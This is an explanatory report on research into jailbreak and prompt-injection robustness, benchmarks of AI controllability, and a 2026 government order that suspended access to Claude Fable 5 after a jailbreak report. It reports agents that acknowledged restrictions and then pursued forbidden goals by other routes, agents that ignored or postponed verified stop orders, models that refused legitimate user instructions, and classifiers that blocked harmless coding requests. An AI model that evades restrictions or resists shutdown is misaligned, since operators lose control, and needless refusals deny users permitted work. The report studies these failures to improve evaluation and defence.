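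A model asked to reason more may not reason usefully. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini think less and so become easier to attack, though it worked less well on o1-preview. At most reasoning settings, attacks also succeeded more often when the model reasoned for unusually long. In these cases, the model seemed to get stuck in unproductive loops. Comparing long and short reasoning at a single setting could therefore suggest that reasoning makes models less robust, even though raising the setting usually made them more robust.

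### Replications on open models

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the experiment on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They controlled the length of the reasoning by prompting a model to continue if it stopped early and making it answer if it reached its limit.

More reasoning helped when the model had an explicit rule to apply. The prompts told the model not to follow instructions in the data it was processing. When the reasoning limit was raised from 100 to 16,000 tokens, one model, QwQ-32B, went from ignoring about 35% of injected instructions to ignoring about 75%. Its success rate at keeping a secret key also rose, from about 60% to 80%. Part of these gains may arise because a model designed for long reasoning performs badly when it is cut off after 100 tokens.

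Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of harmful requests regardless of the limit. Most of these requests were plain, so the result reflects a model's willingness to refuse more than its resistance to disguised requests. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports a similarly small difference for plain requests, with Claude Opus 4.1 responding harmlessly 98.5% of the time in standard mode and 99.1% with extended thinking.

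Longer reasoning also creates more text that can contain something harmful. Even if each token is very unlikely to reveal forbidden content, the chance that at least one does grows with length. Wu and colleagues scored the reasoning itself and found that it contained unsafe material more often at higher reasoning limits. This matters most when outsiders can read the reasoning and the attacker wants information from it. It matters less for a prompt injection, because a model may repeat a planted instruction in its reasoning and still decline to follow it. But a model that can use tools while it reasons may act before it reaches its final answer. In a simulated test of such tool use, one model's robustness fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning limit rose to 8,000 tokens.

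### Reasoning on and off in newer models

Most other comparisons of reasoning settings have found small effects. In the 2025 competition, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found that reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust and made a negligible difference to o3-mini.

Several later tests used prompt injection. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained a model to write injections and tested them on GPT-5.6 Terra. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen-Flash. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.8, and *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary on a personal website, gives Anthropic's results for Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The table shows attack success rates from these tests, along with Dziemian and colleagues'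 comparison of two versions of Kimi K2.

| Model | Test | Less or no reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Replayed attacks from the 2026 competition | 35% | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Attacks by a trained model, low and high effort | 19.4% | 17.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Computer use | 14.4% | 12.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Computer use | 0.39% | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser use, with safeguards | 0% | 0.5% |
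| Qwen-Flash | Ordinary injections, banking tasks | 33% | 66% |

Reasoning helped three of these models a little, though for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 the rates are so low that the differences mean little. Reasoning made Qwen-Flash much more vulnerable, both here and in nearly all of its other tests. The researchers think it made the model better at carrying out complicated instructions but not at recognising which ones were malicious. Zaremba and colleagues saw the same effect at low levels of reasoning, but in their tests more reasoning eventually reversed it.

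The Kimi comparison isolates the effect of reasoning less well than the others because its developer released the two versions as separate models, whose training may differ. People had also developed some of the replayed attacks against the reasoning version but none against the other, so the test may understate the benefit of reasoning. The attacker in *Climbing the Hill* was trained against GPT-5.6 Terra but not retrained for each level of effort. An attacker that adapted to high effort might close the small gap.

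*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) notes that switching reasoning on in Qwen-3-32B also changed the model's output format, token allocation and stopping point. Any of these changes, and not only the reasoning itself, could explain a difference between the two modes.

Attackers can also target the reasoning itself. *Strong but Brittle* (2025) tested such jailbreaks on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. Two of the jailbreaks succeeded more than 85% of the time at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Reasoning also doesn't necessarily help a model that acts as a filter. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026), every model tested was worse at detecting attacks when reasoning was on, although the researchers allowed only a small amount of it.

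### Why reasoning may depend on training

Zaremba and colleagues list what a model needs to resist an attack. It has to distinguish instructions from data in its input. There has to be a rule that settles the case, and the model has to know that rule and apply it to an input unlike those in its training. They think more reasoning helps only with applying the rule. The rest has to come from training or from the instructions.

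Experiments with images support this. Zaremba and colleagues found that more reasoning only reduced the success rate of attacks using subtly altered pictures from 46% to 39%. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) proposed that reasoning helps more when a model's training has covered inputs like the attacked ones. They compared three related models with no, moderate or heavy adversarial training. Each model had to describe a picture that an attacker had altered to make the model produce a certain sentence. The researchers then added an instruction to ignore any text in the picture.

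The instruction made the most heavily trained model much harder to attack, made little difference to the moderately trained one, and made the untrained one easier to attack. In another test, a reasoning model gained little from longer reasoning until the researchers gave the part that processes images some adversarial training, after which longer reasoning helped considerably more. McDonald and colleagues found that differences in model size didn't explain their results. The experiments used altered images, so they are only indirect evidence about text jailbreaks.

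### Cause, aid or neither

The evidence best fits the view that capability aids safety training. Size alone gave no reliable protection, as Howe and colleagues found that larger classifiers were not consistently more robust before any safety training. But larger models learned more from each example of an attack and coped better with slight variations on it. More reasoning helped models apply clear rules they already had, and it made o1-preview harder for people to jailbreak.

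Extra capability seems to improve robustness modestly in leading models. Raising GPT-5.6 Terra from low to high effort reduced successful attacks by about a tenth. By contrast, when OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini to rank its instructions, the share of tasks that human attackers could break fell by two-thirds while its GPQA score stayed the same. The attacks differed, so these figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that good safety training improves robustness more than extra capability does.

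A developer could test this properly by training models of five sizes on the same text, then making three versions of each size with no safety training, a little, or a lot. Attackers would have the same budget for each of the 15 models and could adapt their attacks to each one, but wouldn't know which one they were attacking. The developer would run the models without filters and measure how often each one refused harmless requests.

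Models without safety training have no refusals for a jailbreak to get around. The experiment would therefore need some rules given to every model in its instructions, such as keeping a password secret, as well as rules learned in safety training.

If $C$ is capability, measured from the smallest model upwards, and $T$ is the amount of safety training, the researchers could fit

$$\text{logit}(\text{share of attacks that fail}) = a + bC + dT + e(C \times T)$$

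A positive $b$ would mean that capability brings robustness even without safety training. A positive $e$ would mean that capability aids safety training, so that each unit of training adds more robustness to a more capable model. If both were close to zero, capability would neither bring robustness by itself nor aid safety training. The researchers should fit the equation twice, measuring $T$ once by the number of examples and once by computation, because Howe and colleagues' results suggest that the two measures could give different answers.

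Researchers would need about 900 independent attempts on each model to detect a fall in the attack success rate from 20% to 15%. They would also have to train each model several times, because two runs of the same recipe can differ. Testing every model at several levels of reasoning would show whether reasoning helps more after more safety training, as McDonald and colleagues found with images. Outside researchers could run a small version of this experiment on open models, but only a leading developer could run it on models as capable as the ones that developer sells.

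## Do models that resist jailbreaks also obey the right people?

Several groups published direct tests of controllability in 2026. If jailbreak scores could replace such tests, the models that best resist jailbreaks should also be the ones that users can direct and operators can stop.

### A conversation as a control process

Engineers call a system controllable if an operator can bring it to any desired state from any starting point. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to language models.

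Cheng and colleagues treat a conversation as a series of steps that starts from an opening text $x_0$. At each turn the user supplies an input $u$, the model produces a new text $x$, and a program measures one property of that text, $y$. In one of their examples, the property is length. A user asks for a string of five characters and gets "A string", which has eight. The user points out the error and gets "Cake", which has four, then corrects the model again and gets "Cakes".

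The reachable set for an opening contains every value of $y$ that a user can produce from that opening with some series of inputs. The controllable set contains every value that a user can reach from nearly all openings (at least a fraction $1-\alpha$).

Nobody can try every input, so the researchers estimate the reachable set by sampling. They divide the possible values of $y$ into $N$ bins and ignore any bin that the model lands in less often than some small probability $p$. Each remaining bin has at most a $(1-p)^m$ chance of never coming up in $m$ independent conversations. The chance of missing at least one of them is therefore at most $N(1-p)^m$. To keep that below $\delta$, a tester needs

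$$m \ge \frac{\ln(\delta/N)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

conversations, and never fewer than $N$. With 10 bins and both $p$ and $\delta$ at 0.05, that comes to 104. When Cheng and colleagues checked this figure on one model, about 40 conversations were enough, so the formula errs on the side of caution. It assumes nothing about how the model works.

A similar formula gives the number of openings to sample:

$$k \ge \frac{\ln(\epsilon\,\delta_C)}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

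Here $\epsilon$ is the error the tester will tolerate in the controllable set, and $\delta_C$ is the chance of exceeding it. If $\alpha = 0.1$, $\epsilon = 0.05$ and the overall 5% chance of failure is split about evenly between the two stages, a tester needs 64 openings and 198 conversations from each, or nearly 12,700 conversations in all.

The method keeps a value only if the user reached it from every sampledopening, which can be stricter than the definition requires. When $\alpha = 0.1$, a value that is reachable from 95% of openings meets the definition. But if it is unreachable from the other 5%, it has only about a 4% chance of being kept after 64 openings. The method may therefore label a model "not controllable" because of a few unlucky openings.

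### Simple requests that models fail

In the main experiment on text, Cheng and colleagues asked three small open models for a story with a given formality between 0 and 1. A classifier scored each story. If the score missed the target, the next message gave the model the target and the actual score and asked it to try again, for up to five turns. The exchanges opened with unrelated lines of conversation.

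None of the three models was controllable over the full range when given only the request, and all of them leaned towards formal text. When the first message also included five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the full range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B still did not. Feedback often made the models overshoot the target instead of settling on it.

The models did worse on some requests that look easier. Gemma3-4B was the best at producing strings of 1 to 10 characters, but it covered only 80% of the lengths. When asked for sentences with a given average word length, Gemma3-4B covered 61% of the range. Qwen3-4B covered 7% and often fell back on stock sentences such as the one about the quick brown fox. Neither Gemma3-4B nor SmolLM3-3B was fully controllable when asked for an even or odd number, although SmolLM3-3B usually gave the right kind.

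A model can also be able to produce an output without producing it on request. A value counts as controllable if some request produces it, even if a request for that value produces something else. Two image generators could produce every level of colour saturation, but the correlation between the level requested and the level produced was below 0.1, so a user could eventually get any level but wouldn't know what to ask for.

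Among Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the controllable share of the formality range rose with size. Accuracy improved mostly among the smallest models and levelled off at about 4 billion parameters. The largest model still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for choosing a level at random. So capability seems to make models easier to direct, at least at this small scale. Leading models would probably do much better on these tasks, and Cheng and colleagues stress that each result holds only for the setting they tested.

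They did not test attacks, and they mention adversarial inputs only as a future use. But their definitions fit jailbreaks well, because a robust model is one whose forbidden outputs lie outside the attacker's reachable set. With just two bins, safe and unsafe, and $p = 0.001$, a tester who saw no unsafe answer in 3,688 conversations could be 95% confident that such answers occur less than once in a thousand conversations. That guarantee covers only inputs like the tester's own, while an attacker looks for inputs the tester never thought of. A developer wants the reachable set to be large for users and small for attackers, and has to measure the two separately.

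### Restricted tasks for agents

*GenCtrl* tests whether a user can get a particular kind of text. For an agent that uses tools, it matters more whether someone can stop or restrict it. *AI Safety Requires Effective Controllability* (Li, Feng and Sun, 2026) defines controllability as the ability to interrupt, override, redirect or constrain a running system, while keeping it useful when nobody intervenes.

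Li and colleagues distinguish alignment, which shapes what a system does by default, from controllability, which determines whether authorised people can step in when the default is wrong. They argue that control matters most when alignment is imperfect or uncertain, in reply to the possible objection that a well-aligned model would defer to those people anyway. That is a good reason to measure the two separately, though it doesn't show how often they diverge.

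The ControlBench benchmark has 900 tasks, 150 in each of six risk categories, such as evading company rules or gathering information about internal systems. Each task combines an objective, a restriction, a behaviour the restriction rules out, and a criterion for judging whether the agent went ahead anyway. The agents ran in isolated environments containing fake passwords and keys. All the reported results come from one model, GPT-5.2, running in the open-source agent software OpenClaw. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, judged what each agent had done.

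| Setting | All tasks | Internal reconnaissance | Keeping unauthorised access |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw alone | 63% | 93% | 75% |
| With public safety add-ons (SafeSkills) | 58% | 90% | 71% |
| With automatically selected add-ons (AutoSkills) | 59% | 91% | 72% |

The figures are the share of tasks in which the agent continued the restricted behaviour. AutoSkills added lessons from the agent's earlier failures to its instructions for later tasks, but this barely helped. Even the small improvements may be partly due to a shorter time limit, because agents with the add-ons had 600 seconds instead of 900. Li and colleagues found that agents often acknowledged a restriction, added cautious language, and then pursued the forbidden goal by another route.

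ControlBench reports no separate jailbreak or refusal score, so it can't show whether agents that resist jailbreaks are easier to control. Its design would make that comparison difficult anyway, because Li and colleagues generated the candidate tasks with jailbreak strategies and the judge decided whether the agent's behaviour was harmful. One published example asks for permanent remote access to a machine under the pretence of a security audit, which is a jailbreak attempt by most definitions. A high failure rate on such tasks shows that restrictions did not hold against disguised harmful requests, but it shows much less about whether the agent would stop an ordinary task on command.

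The benchmark also leaves out half of its own definition, because it doesn't measure whether the agent remains useful when nobody intervenes.

### Steering by owners and by attackers

*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) distinguishes authorised from unauthorised steerability. Authorised steerability is how reliably a model's builders and users can get the behaviour they intend, while unauthorised steerability is how easily attackers can get prohibited behaviour. The paper sets out three hypotheses. One is that a system can be far more capable than people and still be highly steerable. Another, called control collapse, is that interventions stop working as capability and autonomy grow. The last is that the gap between authorised and unauthorised steerability remains small, so whatever makes a model easy for its owner to control also makes it easy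 to misuse.

His experiment used 76 scenarios designed to bring out behaviour such as avoiding shutdown, escaping monitoring or making copies of itself. He added a short passage to the end of each prompt. One version encouraged the model to protect its ability to finish the task, and the other told it to be transparent and accept being overridden. He tested two sizes of Qwen3, each in three variants: the base model, one trained to follow instructions (Instruct), and one trained for longer reasoning (Thinking). GPT-5.2 judged the responses.

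| Model | Unwanted behaviour when encouraged | When discouraged | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B Base | 65.9% | 23.5% | 42.4 |
| 30B Base | 60.0% | 25.4% | 34.7 |
| 4B Instruct | 71.8% | 4.2% | 67.6 |
| 30B Instruct | 81.7% | 2.8% | 78.9 |
| 4B Thinking | 81.7% | 9.9% | 71.8 |
| 30B Thinking | 73.2% | 4.2% | 69.0 |

Training had a large effect. A sentence or two moved the Instruct and Thinking models by about 70 points or more, roughly twice as far as it moved the base models. Size had no consistent effect. The gap grew with size for the Instruct models and shrank for the other two versions. Hoscilowicz notes that the larger trained models misbehaved less when discouraged, but for the Instruct models the difference is a single response, and he warns against reading much into differences of a few points. The 30B Instruct model also refused about 20% of the discouraged scenarios outright,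 compared with about 6% for the smaller one.

These results show no sign of control collapse, but they cover only two sizes of one model family, which is a weak test. They also don't test the hypothesis about authorised and unauthorised steering, because both passages appeared in the same part of the prompt with nothing to show who wrote them. A large gap therefore helps an attacker who can write to that part of the prompt as much as it helps the owner. To test the hypothesis, an experiment would have to give the model the same instruction once from the owner and once from an outsider, and compare how often it follows each.

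### Genuine and planted stop orders

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) came close to doing this with orders to stop. They took recordings of agents working on programming tasks, cut each off partway through, inserted a stop request, and observed what the model did next. The requests ranged from a plain "Stop now, please" to a notice that the agent had nearly used up its budget. They gave seven models six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 recordings, for 63,000 tests.

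In the main tests, the agent could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its trusted operator. A smaller set of tests used the same requests as plain text without a signature, so the agent could not check who sent them. Finally, the researchers hid a stop request in data that the agent read during its task, such as a spreadsheet or a code file. The agent should ignore this kind of request, which is called a prompt injection. The table gives results for Terminal-Bench 2, one of the collections of tasks.

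| Model | Ignored a signed stop | Ignored an unsigned stop | Obeyed a planted stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Claude Fable 5 resists jailbreaks but sometimes ignores legitimate orders. It withstood every attack in FAR.AI's tests and obeyed only one planted stop request, but it also ignored almost a quarter of the real stop requests that carried no signature. An operator who just typed "stop" therefore could not have relied on it to comply. Its caution is understandable, since it had no way to tell a real unsigned request from a fake one, and it obeyed every signed stop request on these tasks.

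Gemini 3.1 Pro is the opposite case, an obedient model that is easy to jailbreak. It nearly always stopped when its operator told it to, whether or not the request was signed. It also stopped for 26 of the 32 planted requests, and FAR.AI found it far easier to jailbreak than Fable 5. But the trade-off between robustness and obedience isn't strict. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's attacks and almost always obeyed real requests to stop, though it also obeyed 12 of the planted ones.

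Models that ignored more unsigned stops tended to obey fewer planted requests, with a rank correlation of about 0.74. Seven models and 32 planted requests are too few for a precise estimate, but the direction makes sense because a model that can't check who sent a message can only be more or less trusting of all such messages. A signature gives it another way to decide, and Fable 5's results show how much that can help. Biyani and colleagues didn't repeat the planted requests with signature checking available, so it is unknown whether Gemini would have used it to reject them.

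Agents sometimes disobeyed even after confirming who had sent the request. In recordings of real developers' work, about 61% of the failures to stop came after the agent had checked the signature and found it genuine. Kimi K3 once confirmed a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". When told in a stop request that it had used 95% of its token budget, Kimi K3 decided to apply its fix quickly before the tokens ran out. These are clearer failures of control than Fable 5's, because the agent had verified that its operator had told it to stop.

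The tests covered only how the agent responded to requests it received, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score.

### Stopping an agent without its cooperation

In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) gave agents a routine server check and sent a halt message after their first or second command. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both now old models, never stopped in 40 runs. When the message appeared in the output of a command, they didn't mention it. When it appeared in the conversation, they acknowledged it in all 20 runs but finished the task anyway. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped 80% of the time.

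Munirathinam then wrapped the agent in a small program that watched for the halt message and ended the session itself. This worked in all 120 runs across six models, compared with 23% when the models had to stop themselves. The program would also need to check who sent the message, or an attacker could shut the agent down with a fake one. But it shows that an operator can reliably control a system built on a disobedient model, just as a filter can make a system robust when the model inside it is not.

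### Resisting an instruction or a person

Bühler, Exler and colleagues (2026), in *The Pushback Paradox*, propose separate measures of a model's willingness to stop and its resistance to exploitation. They adapted a psychology experiment in which children choose between one marshmallow now and two later. In one version, the user told the model to take a marshmallow immediately even though waiting brought a larger reward, and the researchers called the model exploitable if it obeyed. In the other, the user told it to wait even though taking one immediately brought a larger reward, and the researchers called it stoppable if it obeyed.

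Seven of the 12 models followed both the order to wait and the order to take the worse deal. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini resisted both, and Opus 4.6 often described the instruction as a test or an attempt at manipulation. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 waited when told to but refused the worse deal. The remaining model, a small version of Qwen3, mostly misunderstood when the game ended.

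The change between two Claude releases suggests that training can greatly alter stoppability. Opus 4.6 obeyed the order to wait in 1 of 20 trials and Opus 4.7 in all 20, while both always refused the order to take. But it is questionable to call a model "exploitable" for following the order to take, because the same user gave both orders and is entitled to accept a smaller reward. A model that refuses has overruled someone with authority over it, so the experiment distinguishes between two kinds of instruction but not between legitimate users and attackers.

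### The same models on both kinds of test

OpenAI (2025) made the most direct comparison, running its safety tests on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and on four of its own models. The tests measured jailbreak robustness and whether a model followed the deploying business's system message when a user pressed it to do something else.

The two kinds of test ranked the models differently. The Claude models did best at keeping to the system message, slightly ahead of OpenAI's o3 and further ahead of the rest, but they did worse than o3 and o4-mini on jailbreaks. A buyer who used the jailbreak results to choose the model that would most reliably follow a business's instructions would have picked the wrong one.

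The difference may be smaller than it looks. OpenAI's testers found the user messages by attacking particular OpenAI models, then reused them on other models, which gave Claude an advantage. In one of the jailbreak tests, Claude matched o3 once OpenAI accounted for the automatic grader's mistakes. OpenAI warns against sweeping conclusions.

Individual responses show more clearly that a model can resist a jailbreak and still disobey the business that deployed it. In one test, the system message told Sonnet 4 to reply "Haha, nice try!" to anything except the right password. When an attacker tried to make it reveal its instructions, Sonnet 4 recognised the trick and refused, but it explained that it was an AI made by Anthropic instead of giving the required reply. In a similar test, o3 gave a standard refusal instead of the required reply. A jailbreak test would have counted both responses as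 successes because both resisted the attack.

### The part of controllability that jailbreak tests cover

Controllability includes directing, restricting, correcting and stopping a model. Jailbreak tests cover restriction, and only for the rules and attackers that a test includes.

| Part of controllability | What the right person needs | What a jailbreak score covers |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | The model keeps to a rule when someone tries to get around it | This, for the tested rules and attacks |
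| Direct | The model does a permitted task as requested | Nothing, though an over-refusal rate catches needless refusals |
| Correct | The model changes course when told about a mistake | Nothing |
| Stop | The model ends a task when someone with authority says so | Nothing |

A jailbreak score usually measures the developer's control over the model, because most tests use rules that the developer trained into it. If the rule comes from a system message, as in OpenAI's password tests, the score also gives some evidence of the deploying business's control. It gives almost no evidence of the user's control, because the user normally plays the attacker.

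Prompt-injection tests cover somewhat more than jailbreak tests, since a successful injection can divert an agent from its user's task without breaking any of the developer's rules. But both measure only what an attacker achieves. No attacker was involved when Kimi K3 postponed a shutdown it had just verified, so neither kind of test would have recorded a failure.

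## What a jailbreak finding can decide about a model's release

In June 2026, a jailbreak report led the US government to restrict access to two of Anthropic's newest models, and Anthropic responded by withdrawing both from all users. The government, the company and outside security experts disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was and had no agreed way to settle the question.

### The order of June 12

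Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted organisations for defensive security work.

Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

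According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, called the finding a narrow potential jailbreak that revealed only minor, previously known vulnerabilities. The company complied but argued that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It supported giving the government legal power to block unsafe models, as long as the process was transparent and based on technical facts.

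*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives more of the government's side. The administration described its source as a "highly credible trusted partner" and issued the order after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model.

Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models tested on the exploit reproduced the demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. This is good evidence that the reported answers gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that the technique was harmless, because the tests covered only known, simple vulnerabilities, and the technique might still have helped someone find new and difficult ones.

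Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic had shown the research, also opposed the order. Kahn (2026) reports that she found the jailbreak easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk. Techzine reports that more than a hundred security experts called on the government to rescind the order.

### How access returned

On June 26, the government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and the public regained access the next day, 19 days after the order.

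Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed they were extremely strong. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. The law firm Steptoe describes commitments like these as conditions for the model's return.

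The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris, in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, had argued that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would only weaken the model for defenders. She was right that it would weaken the model for defenders, but whether the behaviour can be meaningfully fixed depends on how well the classifier works against new versions of the technique. The 99% figure covers only the version in Amazon's report, and attackers can adapt.

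### Jailbreaks that reach only harmless requests

Anthropic argues that Amazon's researchers got past a rule without reaching the harm it was meant to prevent. Fable 5's classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. Anthropic made this margin much wider than in any earlier release so that the classifiers would miss fewer dangerous requests.

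Anthropic therefore distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak. A minor one gets an answer to a request inside the safety margin. A narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a class of them. The company considered every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June to be minor.

A simple count of jailbreaks is a poor basis for a release decision. If a developer blocks harmless requests as a precaution, anyone who gets one answered has found a jailbreak. A developer that allowed the same requests would have no jailbreak to report, although its users could get the same answers. Punishing every jailbreak equally would therefore encourage developers to forbid less.

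The developer decides where its safety margin ends, so it has an interest in describing a finding as minor. An outside assessor therefore needs to see the answers the attacker obtained, not just the developer's label for them.

### Anthropic's severity scale

After the models returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), has five levels, from CJS-0 for informational findings to CJS-4 for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

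An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores to get an initial level.

| Axis | Higher score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output matches expert work or greatly speeds up experts | Existing tools already provide the same help |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works on the first or second try, with little skill | It needs skilled prompting and many retries |
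| Discoverability | The technique is public | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential |

If the capability gain is zero, the assessor rates the finding CJS-0 and stops. Otherwise, the assessor can't lower the initial level but can raise it if the jailbreak produces one exceptionally dangerous result, has no quick fix, or becomes worse when combined with other known jailbreaks.

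The baseline for capability gain changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been severe if it had let a model find the vulnerability before anyone else. The same answer today would score CJS-0, because every scanner detects the vulnerability.

Anthropic intends to match its response to a jailbreak's severity level. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple a power grid, it promises to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. It also set up a page on a reward platform where researchers can submit jailbreaks, and planned to have a team monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

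Adding the scores makes sense if they work like logarithms, with each extra point on any axis multiplying the risk by about the same amount, which is a strong assumption. Suppose all four axes run from 0 to 4. A public, easy technique with little capability gain and little breadth might score 1 + 1 + 4 + 4, or 10. A secret, difficult technique that gives expert-level help with many attacks might score 4 + 4 + 1 + 1, which is also 10. A government would probably want to treat these differently. Under Anthropic's rules, an assessor can raise the second rating but not lower the first.

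### Two hypothetical findings

Two hypothetical cases show how the scale can reverse the impression that an attack success rate gives. In the first, someone publishes a prompt that gets a model to explain a textbook software vulnerability on 95% of attempts. In the second, a team spends two months developing a technique that gets the model to write working attacks on previously unknown vulnerabilities in many kinds of software. The technique works on 5% of attempts, and the team reports it privately.

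| | Public prompt | Private technique |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | None | Very high |
| Breadth | Not scored | High |
| Ease of weaponisation | Not scored | Low, because most attempts fail |
| Discoverability | Not scored | Zero while it stays confidential |
| Result | CJS-0 | Depends on the total, with good reason to raise it |

The first jailbreak succeeds 19 times as often but needs no urgent response. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that Anthropic gave a CJS-0 rating to a similar example, based on common tutorials.

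The second finding is urgent even though the team kept it secret, because a leak would raise the technique's discoverability score from zero to the maximum without any change in the model. The technique would then resemble another of Anthropic's examples, a public prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, which the company rated CJS-4.

The 5% success rate also offers less protection than it seems to. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 99% chance of at least one success in 100 tries. Needing retries lowers the score for ease of weaponisation, but with a script they take almost no extra effort. The need for retries could matter more if the developer monitors its service and bans the account before the attack succeeds.

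### Questions beyond "it was jailbroken"

A decision about release needs answers to at least five questions. The Fable 5 case shows how far the public evidence answered them.

| Question | Evidence in the Fable 5 case |
|---|---|
| How much effort does the jailbreak take? | Moussouris found it easy |
| How many forbidden requests does it open? | Anthropic called it narrow |
| How useful are the answers? | They identified known vulnerabilities and included one exploit demonstration |
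| Is the same help available elsewhere? | Other models reproduced the reported results in Anthropic's tests |
| How fast can the developer fix it? | Anthropic had a new classifier within 18 days, at the cost of more false alarms |

The effort needed to repeat a jailbreak can matter more than the time a team took to find it, because that effort determines how many people could use the technique after a leak. The team also has to test how useful the model's answers are under the jailbreak, since some ways of disguising a request make a model much less accurate.

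How quickly a developer fixes a jailbreak determines how long attackers can use it. Anthropic doesn't rate this on a separate axis and treats the lack of a quick fix only as a reason to raise the level. This may be enough for a company that runs its model on its own servers, because it can add a filter or suspend access. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies, so it has to answer all these questions before release.

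CNAS proposes a similar assessment but adds depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a whole conversation or a long task carried out by an agent. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute jailbroke single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours but needed days to extend the attack to agents working over many steps. A finding that covers only single exchanges may therefore be weak evidence that the jailbreak would work for a long cyberattack.

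The damage a jailbreak can do also depends on where the model is deployed. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* gives the example of a technique that works on both a customer-service chatbot and an agent that controls a company's live computer systems. The technique would get the same score in both cases but could do much more damage through the agent.

CNAS also lists responses between ignoring a jailbreak and withdrawing the model. A developer can block the particular technique, strengthen its safeguards more broadly or allow access only to people whose identity it has verified. The government can help likely targets improve their own security. The June order fitted the risk poorly by comparison, because a jailbreak works just as well for a US citizen as for a foreign national.

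### The case for acting strictly, and for tolerance

A government has some good reasons to act on the first credible report of a jailbreak. It may not have time to establish how far the technique extends, and the company that knows the most about the model would lose money by withdrawing it. A narrow finding can be the first sign of a broader weakness. Even after the developer fixes the jailbreak, attackers may keep what they learned from it, so a government that waits for proof of harm could act too late.

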